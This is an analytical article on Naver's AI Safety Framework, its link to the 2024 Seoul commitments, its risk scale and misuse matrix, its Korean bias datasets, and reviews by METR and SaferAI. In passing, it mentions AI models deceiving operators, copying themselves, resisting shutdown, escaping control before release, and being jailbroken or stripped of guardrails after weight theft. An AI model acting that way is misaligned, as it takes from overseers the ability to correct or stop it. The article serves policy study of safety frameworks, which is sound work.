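# Naver's AI Safety Framework: why it was written, how it works and how outsiders judge it

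## Why did Naver write a safety framework?

Naver's AI Safety Framework (ASF) is the South Korean internet company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI systems. Naver published it on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing voluntary international promises on AI safety in Seoul. The policy covers two risks, the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI, with a separate assessment tool for each. The second version, ASF 2.0, appeared on 7 July 2026 and centres on services instead of models. In it, NAVER (2026) calls the first version "ASF Beta".

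Lee Hae-jin founded Naver (NAVER in its own publications) in June 1999, and the company grew out of a search engine. In its integrated report for 2024, NAVER (2025) describes itself as South Korea's number one platform and lists search, advertising, shopping, payments, online comics and cloud computing among its businesses. It had about 4,600 employees at the end of 2024. Choi Soo-yeon has been chief executive since March 2022.

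In August 2023, Naver launched HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Naver built it around Korean. One argument for doing so is that Korean costs more to process with software designed for English. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and such software splits Korean into many more tokens. *HyperCLOVA X*, a text on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, cites an experiment in which Korean cost 347% more than English to process with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other argument concerns knowledge of Korea. The same text gives the example of ChatGPT inventing a story in which King Sejong, a fifteenth-century ruler, threw a MacBook. The text calls HyperCLOVA X "our" model, so it reads as Naver's own advocacy.

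A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. The company usually names specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it must strengthen safeguards or halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written such policies before the Seoul summit. Naver's framework instead developed from several years of work on the ethics of consumer services.

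### From ethics principles to the framework

Naver published its AI Ethics Principles in 2021. A year later it introduced the Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC), an internal process for checking AI services against those principles and addressing concerns before they reached users. CHEC focused on individual products, and in a later account of the process Naver stresses cooperation with the people who plan and build each service.

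International meetings led Naver to address severe risk in its public statements. In November 2023, Naver took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held with representatives of 28 governments. In an August 2024 blog post, NAVER (2024) says that participants identified three kinds of risk there: technological limitations, misuse and loss of control. The 2024 framework's two categories are misuse and loss of control.

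On 1 January 2024 Naver set up the Future AI Center, a unit of about 100 people for AI safety and technology that reported directly to Choi. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, the company did so to align with global efforts on AI safety. Naver therefore had a team for AI safety almost five months before the Seoul summit.

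That summit ran on 21 and 22 May 2024. Naver signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, and Lee told the assembled leaders that a "NAVER AI Safety Framework" would appear the next month. In early June, Choi spoke of the framework at a conference in Daejeon as something the company already had. Naver published it on its technology channel on 17 June and released an English web version on 7 August. Some later press accounts confuse the announcement at the summit with the publication. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026), for example, states that Naver unveiled the framework at the summit.

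### What Naver signed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments jointly announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's official page is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and an archive of AI governance documents also has a full copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies initially signed, including two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics.

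Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs set out the substance. Signatories undertake to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment has to consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
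2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, take input from trusted parties such as their home governments, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. Explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, among them changes to a model's behaviour and security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).
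4. Lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take account of emerging standards and science.
6. Maintain internal governance, with assigned roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
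7. Report publicly on how they carry out these promises, except where that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Trusted parties, including home governments, should still get the more detailed information.
8. Explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Signatories also affirm a list of current good practices, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

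The fourth promise is the most demanding, and it depends on the second, because a company that never sets a threshold can't be said to have crossed it. Apparently for this reason, the text also states that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. The wording is loose elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" recurs, there is no penalty for falling short, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

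The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Naver calls HyperCLOVA X a frontier AI model in the August 2024 post, so it could not plausibly argue, as a company with weaker models could, that the commitments required little of it.

### Who published, and whether Naver was first in Korea

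METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. An undated copy of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. Any of the six may have published a framework since, as Nvidia did after an earlier copy listed it among the companies without one.

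Several of these companies joined after May 2024. Of the original sixteen, ten had published a framework by the time of the later copy, four had not, and METR listed IBM and Samsung separately. Naver published its framework almost eight months before the deadline.

On the day of publication, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework "the first attempt of its kind in South Korea". The article doesn't compare Naver with other Korean companies. The rest of it closely follows Naver's announcement, so the claim may have come from the company, though it does not appear in the English release. The claim is plausible if it means that Naver was the first Korean company to write a frontier safety framework. Samsung was the only other Korean company among the original signatories, and its later entry in METR's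 list is a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other appliance. METR does not count it among the frontier frameworks. The claim is much harder to support if it means that no Korean company had a safety process for AI before June 2024, and Naver's own CHEC is a partial counterexample.

### The reasons Naver gives

The first reason Naver gives is public concern. In the English text of the framework, NAVER (2024) writes that the policy "is designed to address societal concerns around AI safety", and it introduces both risk categories as harms that many people voice concern over. The Korean original emphasizes these concerns more. There NAVER (2024) writes that loss of control is not the sort of risk that grows steadily as performance improves, that some people hold it could arise in more advanced systems, and that the company thinks it should keep watch in view of such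 concerns. Naver itself takes the risk seriously in the English version, but the Korean wording is more cautious, and a reader could conclude from it that Naver was responding to a fear it didn't share.

Naver also cites the international discussion of AI safety as a reason. It writes in Korean that it wants to make the framework concrete in line with the "global flow", and in both languages it promises updates as that discussion develops. It intends to work with bodies including the networks of national AI safety institutes, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association of large AI developers), the United Nations and the OECD.

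The third reason is Naver's own view that the safety of an AI system depends partly on local language, culture and politics, so a developer has to train and test it with local data. A modest form of this claim is hard to dispute, since a test for prejudice written in the United States will contain American stereotypes and miss Korean ones. Naver researchers had worked on this problem. In its 17 June release, the company cites a Korean dataset for reducing bias on sensitive social issues, which it presented at a leading language-processing conference in 2023, together with a method for building similar datasets elsewhere.

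Lee made the much bolder claim at the summit that if a handful of AI systems dominate, people everywhere will learn their history from them. He argued that a search engine returns many results for the user to choose from, whereas an AI system usually gives a single answer, and that children and teenagers are the most exposed to this narrowing. He quoted the line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that whoever controls the past controls the future. He called for many models, each suited to its own region.

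In Lee's view, having another national model in itself improves safety. Under the commitments Naver had just signed, another frontier model is another system to assess and, if necessary, stop. The two ideas are compatible, but they concern different dangers. Cultural fit affects bias, historical error and what young people come to believe. It matters much less for the two risks the framework has tools for, because instructions for a chemical weapon are as dangerous in Korean as in English. Naver could have argued that a model that refuses such a request in English might comply in another language, and that local testing would catch this, but it does not make that argument in the framework.

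### Safety as part of the sovereign AI offer

Naver sells sovereign AI, meaning AI built and controlled within a country and fitted to its language and culture. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Recognized for 'Korean AI' Sovereignty... Joins 'European AI Alliance'*, by the start of 2024 the company was looking for customers in Europe, as it had in the Middle East, and presenting itself as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.

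Naver openly ties the framework to this business. In its June release, "NAVER Unveils AI Safety Framework to Build Secure Sovereign AI Ecosystem", the company announced that it would develop sovereign AI with governments and enterprises outside Korea. Naver writes in the framework's closing pages that it expects this joint work to include finding the uses and risks particular to each culture, improving the benchmarks that measure those risks, and distributing accompanying tools. According to Jie (2024), in *[Innovate Korea] Naver CEO affirms commitment to develop safe, sovereign AI*, Choi mentioned the framework in her Daejeon speech and went straight on to say that Naver could offer "a new alternative" to countries that want to grow an AI industry.

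The argument is commercially useful to Naver. A government that could rent a stronger model from an American company needs a reason to pay for one of its own, such as national pride or control of data. If safety also depends on local knowledge, the foreign model becomes the riskier purchase, and a supplier that has built models outside the English-speaking world has relevant experience that its larger rivals lack.

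Naver may have written the framework to help sell its models, but this is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Naver says that it wants to sell sovereign AI and that safety is part of the offer, but never that it wrote the framework for sales. The English web version of August 2024 (NAVER, 2024), which addressed foreign readers most directly, omits the closing pages on sovereign AI, and a sales document would probably have kept them. The bias research also came before the framework, so Naver did not invent the cultural argument for the launch.

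### Did the Seoul commitments cause it?

In its documents on the framework's origins, Naver never names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the cause. It does not mention them in the Korean or English text of the framework, the release of 17 June, the August 2024 posts or the history in ASF 2.0. The day after the signing, Naver put out a release on Lee's speech that described the summit and announced the framework but did not mention that Naver had signed anything.

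The closest written link is a joint pledge. On 22 May, at a forum on the summit's second day, Naver joined Kakao, LG AI Research, Samsung, OpenAI, Google and others in a separate Seoul business pledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. In the text preserved by "The World and Japan" Database (2024), the companies "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name and promise to develop AI in line with them. The pledge does not mention Naver's framework.

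The timing supports two readings. Lee could give a publication date on the day of the signing, so the drafting must have been well under way, and the Future AI Center had existed since January. This suggests that Naver would have written a framework anyway. But companies usually see such a text before the day they sign it, and Naver may have timed the framework so that it had something to announce in Seoul, at a summit its own government was co-hosting. The summit seems somewhat more likely to explain the date, and Naver's existing plans seem somewhat more likely to explain the decision to have a framework at all. In either case, Naver's signature turned a voluntary project into a public promise, with terms against which outsiders could compare the result.

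## How does the 2024 framework work?

The 2024 framework is a nine-page PDF, and most of its rules are in a few small tables. The risk assessment scale covers loss of control and determines when Naver has to evaluate a system. The risk assessment matrix covers misuse and determines whether Naver may release a system and to whom.

### Several copies of one text

The copies of the framework that Naver has published differ in places. Naver published an English web text in August 2024, and its corporate site also has English and Korean PDFs. Both PDFs give 17 June 2024 as the date of first publication, and neither has a revision date. But their covers list Naver's AI Safety Center as the document's manager, and according to ASF 2.0, Naver established that centre in March 2026. Naver must therefore have edited the PDFs more than twenty months after the date on their covers.

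The edit seems to have been light. The definitions, the scale and the matrix in the English PDF match the web text almost word for word, and the governance page still lists the Future AI Center and omits the newer body. The largest difference is the closing section, "Looking Ahead", which the web text leaves out. It was probably in the Korean original, because NAVER announced the same plans for sovereign AI in its release of 17 June 2024. A stray Korean heading on the last page of the English PDF also looks like a remnant of translation. The web text is the safest evidence of the English rules in 2024, and where the Korean wording differs, its date is somewhat uncertain.

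### What the two risks cover

In the web text, NAVER defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". It adds that this goes far beyond the effects of today's automation, so a call centre that replaces its staff with AI would not count. In the Korean PDF, NAVER describes a grave future risk that people become unable to influence AI systems, and gives the English phrase in brackets. The Korean wording is easier to apply. An evaluator cannot observe the disempowerment of a species in a test, but can at least ask whether people could still correct a system or shut it down.

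Naver defines misuse as the development of "hazardous biochemical weapons" or, much more broadly, any use of a system against its original purpose. That would include a student persuading a customer-service chatbot to write an essay. Naver surely didn't mean this, and earlier in the same text it speaks of people manipulating AI "to catastrophic effect", but it leaves that limit out of the definition.

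The Korean definition covers the development of biochemical substances, without mentioning weapons, and states that the risk exists however advanced the system is. This helps explain why Naver has a separate tool for misuse, since the scale is tied to performance. The assumption that the risk doesn't depend on capability is doubtful in the most serious cases, because someone building a weapon would get little use from a weak model that gets its chemistry wrong but may get real help from a stronger one.

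Naver used the terms "misuse" and "loss of control" more loosely in a blog post of 19 August 2024 than in the framework. It gave disinformation and scams as its examples of misuse, and described loss of control partly as people leaving too many decisions to AI. The third risk in the post was technological limitations, such as false statements and bias. The framework has one sentence on these and no tool for them.

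### The scale for loss of control

Naver sorts AI systems into three classes. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist in the next few years. Future AI does not exist yet. Naver describes hyperscale AI only as "hyper-scale AI systems", which presumably means very large ones.

Naver aims to evaluate frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. It will set a schedule for future AI once its capabilities become clearer. For hyperscale AI, the English tables list the evaluation cycle as "non-existent", and the Korean table of evaluation dates leaves it out.

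The choice of class determines whether Naver has to evaluate a system at all. In one sentence of the August post, Naver calls HyperCLOVA X both a frontier AI model and the world's third hyper-scale generative model. Frontier models require a quarterly evaluation, but hyperscale models require none. The frontier label presumably takes precedence, because the most capable models are usually also very large. But the frontier class is defined relative to the best systems, so a Naver model could drop out of it as rivals improve, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The quarterly evaluation would then lapse. That may be reasonable for a model far behind the best, but Naver doesn't state who decides when a model has left the class.

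Suppose Naver trains Model A with 1 unit of compute (the total amount of calculation used in training) and evaluates it on 1 January. The next routine evaluation is due on 1 April. If Naver finishes a successor, Model B, on 15 February with 6 units, under the sixfold rule it evaluates Model B straight away. If Model B took only 5 units, the evaluation can wait until 1 April, and nothing in the scale prevents Naver from releasing the model before then. The exact threshold is slightly uncertain, because the wording in the June release is "more than six times", which exactly 6 units would not satisfy.

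The threshold for the next early evaluation depends on where Naver starts the count. If it counts from Model B, the next model needs 6 × 6 = 36 units to trigger another early evaluation. The Korean table fits this reading, since it calls for an evaluation each time capability rises sixfold. If every routine evaluation also resets the count, the rule makes a difference only when performance rises sixfold within a single quarter. Sustained for a year, that rate would multiply performance by 6⁴, or 1,296. Steady improvement is most unlikely to be that fast, so on this reading the rule matters mainly when a company moves to a much larger generation of model.

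The example measures compute because "sixfold performance" has no clear meaning without it. A model that scores 20% on a test can improve at most fivefold, to 100%, so it can't trigger the rule on that test, and neither can any other model that starts above 16.7%. A model that goes from 2% to 12% does trigger it, though it still fails most of the questions. The result also depends on whether right or wrong answers are counted. A rise from 40% to 90% correct multiplies the right answers by 2.25 but cuts the wrong ones to a sixth, from 60% to 10%.

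Naver partly recognises the problem. It writes that performance usually grows with size, so the amount of computing "can serve as an indicator". A footnote in the English PDF, missing from the web text, clarifies that this means the computing used to train the system, as does the Korean text. The word "can" leaves Naver free to use another measure. Compute also misses some improvements, because a developer can make an existing model more capable by giving it tools or training it further on good examples, neither of which takes six times the compute. The quarterly evaluation should catch these gains, but up to three months late.

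The scale gives much less detail about the evaluation itself. Naver names no tests for loss of control, such as whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself to another computer or resists being switched off. Naver promises to apply "our standards to look for signs of alarm", but it does not publish the standards, so an outsider cannot tell which result would count as alarming. It also commits to no response to a bad result, such as a halt to training, a delay or extra security. The scale includes dates but no thresholds, although Naver had promised in Seoul to set thresholds.

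Naver may have meant the scale more to study risk than to control it. Its stated purpose is to see whether the risk is "positively correlated" with the advancement of AI systems. One evaluation cannot show a correlation, so Naver would need to measure the risk each quarter and compare the results as its models improved. It does not describe how it would do this.

### The matrix for misuse

To assess the risk of misuse, Naver asks whether a system's purpose is general or special and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. Guardrails are measures that limit what a system will do or who can use it. The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

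| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold the system until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Risk identified: open the system only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy the system |

Naver gives only one example of a special purpose, and the wording differs between versions. It is "biochemical weaponization" in the English texts but the development of biochemical substances in the Korean text. In the June release, Naver likewise says it would admit only users with specific qualifications for "biochemical material development". The Korean version must be the intended one, since no company would offer a weapon-making tool to qualified customers.

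Four invented systems, two of them on Naver's biochemical theme, show how the cells differ:

- A shopping assistant that summarises product reviews has a general purpose and little need for guardrails. Naver deploys it and watches for problems.
- A general chatbot explains, during testing, how to make a nerve agent. Naver withholds it until it reliably refuses. The example Naver gives of a technical measure is a safety update to the HyperCLOVA X models.
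- A program predicts how candidate medicines will behave in the body and reveals little that would help an attacker. Naver opens it to authorised laboratories.
- A program designs new toxic molecules, and no available safeguard separates legitimate requests from dangerous ones. Naver does not deploy it.

The chatbot example shows a problem with sorting systems by purpose. Naver's definition of misuse includes using a system against its purpose, so the label a developer gives a system reveals little about what an attacker could do with it. A general language model may have learned a good deal of chemistry that its developer never meant to teach it. To address this, Naver adds a rule that general systems must not show special-use capabilities. The rule is sound, and probably more important than the matrix, but Naver doesn't explain how it would check whether a capability is inaccessible or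 just doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions. In the web text's table of guardrails, this rule also appears in the row for special-purpose systems, although it applies to general ones.

Nor does Naver define "special" beyond the one example. Cyberattacks, nuclear material and the control of power grids are all plausible candidates. (In the 2026 matrix, NAVER ties the term to a category in South Korean law.)

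The column, which rates the need as "low" or "high", matters even more than the row, because moving from low to high turns a release into a delay or a refusal. Naver provides no test for choosing between the two ratings. In the English text, teams from across the company "identify and calculate the probability of risks" over the system's whole lifecycle, but in the Korean text they assess only whether a risk could occur. Neither version gives a probability at which the need becomes high or makes the rating depend on how many people a misuse could harm, so a small chance of a mass poisoning could receive the same rating as a small chance of a rude answer.

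The rule for deploying systems in the "high" column is also vague. Naver deploys a withheld system once it judges that safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk, but it does not define "sufficiently". The table gives special-purpose systems in that column no route to deployment. In the June release, however, Naver writes that it withholds systems in need of extensive safety measures until the risk is low enough, "regardless of their intended use". Under that wording, the toxin program could eventually reach the market. Naver may not have thought the difference important, since the framework describes such a system as a possibility "in theory".

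### Who makes the decisions

Three bodies handle AI risks under the framework. The Future AI Center brings different teams together to discuss risks at the working level. A risk management working group then decides which risks to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

Giving the final decision to the board, the highest level of the company, is a strength, but the board decides only on cases that reach it. If the teams rate the need for guardrails as low, or the working group considers an issue minor, the launch can go ahead without the board hearing about it. Naver could have required certain cases to go to the board, such as every special-purpose system or every frontier evaluation with a worrying result, but it didn't. The framework also doesn't state who can stop a launch while the board is considering a case.

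The first level, the Future AI Center, also had a double role. It worked on both AI technology and safety, and its leader, Ha Jung-woo, also headed the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud, as The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2024. Involving the people who build a system is useful because they understand it best, but they also have a reason to want it released, and the framework has no independent reviewer at working level to balance this.

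Naver writes in Korean that it is still putting the management structure in place, and in "Looking Ahead" it promises to give the structure "concrete shape". The English web text includes neither statement, so its readers could take the three levels for a complete system.

### What the Korean datasets test

Naver names only three safety datasets in the framework, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, and applies them to the HyperCLOVA X models. Researchers at Naver's AI laboratory built all three with university partners, and the datasets appeared in 2023, before the framework.

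*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 49,000 sensitive questions with 42,000 acceptable and 46,000 unacceptable answers. HyperCLOVA, the predecessor of HyperCLOVA X, generated the questions and answers from Korean news headlines, and crowd workers checked them. Some questions concern divisive issues, others have a clear ethical answer, and others ask for a prediction. An acceptable answer to whether one should invest in Samsung, for example, is that share prices are hard to predict and investors should be careful. The researchers used the data to train a filter that rejects unacceptable answers, which raised the share of acceptable ones by about 25% for HyperCLOVA and 16% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

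*KoSBi* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset on prejudice, with about 34,000 pairs of sentences on 72 social groups that crowd workers labeled as safe or unsafe. The labels depend on context, so "Yes, that is true" is unsafe after a sentence calling some group lazy. A filter trained on these labels reduced biased output by about 16 percentage points on average by choosing the safest of several sentences that a model had written.

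KoBBQ is a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, which Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, adapted from an American one. Translation alone would not have worked. The American test links drug use with poor people, for instance, while the Korean stereotype links it with rich people. The researchers surveyed 100 South Koreans on each stereotype and added categories such as region of origin and educational background. In half of the questions the text doesn't contain the answer, so the only correct choice is "unknown". For these, the bias score is

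(stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) ÷ all answers.

The bias score is 1 for a model that always follows the stereotype and 0 for a model whose errors go equally in both directions. In August and September 2023, Naver's CLOVA X chatbot answered 86% of these questions correctly and had a bias score of 0.058, so it gave about six more stereotyped than opposite answers per hundred. GPT-4 did better, with 97% correct and a bias score of 0.026. The test supports Naver's argument for local data more than it supports the idea that a locally built model will be less prejudiced.

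None of the three datasets tests for either catastrophic risk, that a model would help to make a weapon or that it would escape human control. Lee, Park and colleagues distinguish SQuARe from earlier work on malicious users because they wanted to study what goes wrong when the user means well. The datasets address the technological limitations for which the framework has no tool, but Naver presents them as part of its guardrails in the section on misuse.

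In the framework, Naver describes a public red-teaming event from April 2024. Participants tried to make language models misbehave in seven areas, including cyberattacks, illegal content and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). These are forms of misuse, but biochemical weapons were not one of the seven areas. The filtering method from SQuARe and KoSBi could also work for dangerous chemistry, but Naver would need examples of dangerous requests, labelled by experts, and it mentions no such dataset in the framework.

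## How have outside reviewers judged the 2024 framework?

METR and SaferAI have each compared the 2024 framework with those of the same eleven other companies. METR recorded which elements each framework contains, and SaferAI graded how fully each company commits to good practice. Naver does poorly on both. Both worked from published text, so their findings concern what Naver wrote and not how safely it runs its models.

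### What METR found and did not find

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) compares twelve frameworks on nine elements and lists five for Naver: safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a policy on updates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Nvidia also has five, and only Cohere has fewer.

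METR checks only whether each element is present, which is a low standard, and does not grade its quality. On its index of published frameworks, METR also warns that listing a document does not endorse its substance. All twelve companies have deployment safeguards, accountability and an update policy, so Naver shares three of its five elements with every other company. The other two each appear in nine of the frameworks.

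METR finds no capability thresholds in Naver's framework. Amazon, by contrast, sets its weapons threshold at a model that can instruct a non-expert well enough for them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, which testers can design an experiment to check. They can't design a comparable experiment from Naver's sixfold rule or its undefined "high" need for guardrails.

Naver is the only one of the twelve companies for which METR lists no measures to secure model weights. This is a serious omission because, as METR points out, deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps control of the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers and try to remove its guardrails. Naver's plan to open risky systems only to authorised users would not restrict anyone with a stolen copy.

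The framework also sets conditions for withholding a system from users but none for halting its development. Withholding may be enough for a chatbot with dangerous knowledge of chemistry, provided nobody steals it. It is less adequate against loss of control, because a system could escape its operators' control inside the company before any release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model.

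The last missing element is capability elicitation, which means testing a model without underestimating what it can do. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make one, and a tester who stops at the refusal will wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. To avoid this, testers can train the model further on the task or use a version that has not been trained to refuse. Naver's ban on special-use capabilities in general systems depends on such testing.

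### The promises on thresholds and halting

Two of these gaps, the missing thresholds and the missing conditions for halting development, correspond directly to promises that Naver had made in Seoul.

Naver did not keep its promise on thresholds in the 2024 framework. The framework names two outcomes to prevent, the disempowerment of humanity and the development of biochemical weapons, which arguably count as the examples of intolerable situations that signatories agreed to give. But it does not state how close a model may come to either outcome, how Naver would measure this, or whom Naver consulted. Naver may have had private thresholds, but these would only partly have fulfilled the promise, since signatories also agreed to explain how they chose them.

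Naver partly kept the promise on halting. The matrix requires it to withhold some systems and never deploy others, which is more than Magic, Cohere or Nvidia offers by METR's count. But the framework has no rule for halting development. The deployment rule is also incomplete because, without thresholds, Naver cannot show that the remaining risk is low enough.

Naver did not publish a second version until July 2026, after the deadline of February 2025. One defence of the first version is that Naver published early, and that a first attempt written within weeks of the summit was bound to have gaps, but that would be a good reason to revise the text before the deadline.

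### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the twelve companies in much more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026). SaferAI had published an earlier set of ratings in 2024. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention, 10% for only acknowledging it, 25% for partly addressing it, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

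The four dimensions follow the order in which a company would manage a risk. The company first identifies what could go wrong, then decides how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model is approaching that limit. Treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they still work. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Dimension | Naver | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
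|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 17% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 10% | 18% | 34% | 51% |

Anthropic came first and Naver eleventh, between Magic (11%) and Cohere (8%). Naver scored zero on 42 of the 65 criteria and more than 50% on only three.

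A score of 10% is low, but the benchmark is demanding, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues, who call it aspirational, took their criteria from a risk management framework that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing mark on every criterion, is a fairer comparison because it reflects what AI companies have already put in writing. Naver reaches about a fifth of that ceiling, and the median company about a third.

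### The two high marks

Naver scores 90% for evaluation frequency, the second-highest score after Anthropic's 100%. Seven of the twelve companies score 10% or less. To do well, a company has to set both a fixed interval for evaluations and a trigger linked to the growth of its models. Naver does this with its three-month cycle and sixfold rule. The researchers would still like Naver to explain what it means by "performance" and to tie the trigger to the computing used in development.

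Naver earns this mark for how often it plans to test, which is little evidence of how good the tests are, since a company could meet the same schedule by running a weak test four times a year. Naver scores zero on three neighbouring criteria: showing that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker, considering how later improvements could make a model more capable, and letting outsiders repeat its evaluations.

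Naver's 90% score for board-level oversight, the same as OpenAI's, looks generous. It rests on a single line, in which Naver writes that the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions. The criterion covers oversight of all decisions involving risk, but Naver's board sees only the issues that a working group chooses to raise. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy and receives reports on capabilities and safeguards, yet Anthropic gets 25% because its framework has no designated risk committee.

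These two marks make up about a third of Naver's overall score. The board mark alone accounts for 9 of the 17 points in governance, where Naver ranks seventh, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. If the researchers had given Naver 25% for its board, as they did Anthropic, its overall score would have fallen to about 8%, level with Cohere.

Small differences in rank therefore mean little. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree, and they had two more researchers review every score for consistency. They also publish their reasons so that readers can check them. Naver's description of its governance structure scores 75% in the written reasons but 50% in the full table of results. The discrepancy hardly affects the total, but it shows how imprecise a single score can be. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

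The choice of evidence can change a ranking much more. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues give them 20% and 21%, because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring deployed systems.

### The low marks and the reasons for them

Naver scores zero for containment, meaning security against the theft or escape of a model, because it describes no such measures. The only other company to score zero is xAI. Amazon, which spends nearly three pages on details such as the encryption standards it uses, scores highest at 74%. If Naver described its security as fully as Amazon does, its overall score would rise by about three points, enough to overtake Magic, even if it didn't change how it protects its models.

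Scoring documents has a real weakness, which is that it misses practices a company hasn't published. Naver runs a cloud computing business and presumably has security rules that it left out of the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documents, and overrate companies that promise much and do little. But they say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. They also note that lawmakers have begun to rely on these documents, and that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Their case for expecting public documentation is persuasive for containment, because Naver had promised in Seoul to explain how it would secure unreleased model weights.

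Naver's zero for internal audit is less unusual. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, mention no internal audit team that independently checks whether their controls for AI risk work. Naver had a particular need for such a team because of the Future AI Center's double role.

Naver scores 25% on its coverage of known risks. Stelling and colleagues credit it for including loss of control and biological and chemical dangers, but they find nothing on nuclear or radiological weapons, manipulation, or AI that automates AI research. Naver scores zero on justifying these omissions. The researchers advise it to choose risks from the expert literature instead of relying on harms that "many people voice concern over". This is sound advice, because people don't voice concern over dangers they haven't heard of. Naver's definition of misuse is broad enough to cover several of the missing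 risks, but it gives evaluators no reason to look for them.

Naver receives 10% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a system could lead to harm. Part of the credit comes from a phrase in the English text about teams that "identify and calculate the probability of risks". The Korean wording is weaker, so some of the score may be due to the translation.

Verdicts on Naver's rules for withholding systems depend heavily on what the reviewer is assessing. METR counts the rules as conditions for halting deployment. Stelling and colleagues give Naver 50% for having a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a system, because the matrix sets out clear outcomes but not who decides or on what basis. They give the same rules only 10% on their criterion for pausing development or deployment, because Naver does not specify the level of safety it requires and nothing would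 trigger a pause in development.

Naver also scores zero on assurance processes, the study's term for measures against loss of control. This is a serious gap, because loss of control is one of the two main risks in Naver's framework. The median score is only 6%, however, and even the leading companies mostly describe research that they hope will produce such measures. Naver at least recognises the danger, which Nvidia's framework omits.

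### The other Seoul commitments

Naver comes closest to keeping its Seoul promises on assessment and governance, where it has quarterly evaluations and three levels of decision-making. Stelling and colleagues still give it zero both for naming the person responsible for each risk and for explaining what it would do after an incident, so the assigned roles that signatories promised exist only in outline. Naver's promise to update the framework is consistent with the signatories' agreement to keep improving their approach.

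Naver kept about half of its promise on mitigations, describing restrictions on behaviour and access but no security for the model weights. Stelling and colleagues score the measures it does describe at only 10%, because they consider restricting "special-use capabilities" too vague to show what Naver would build.

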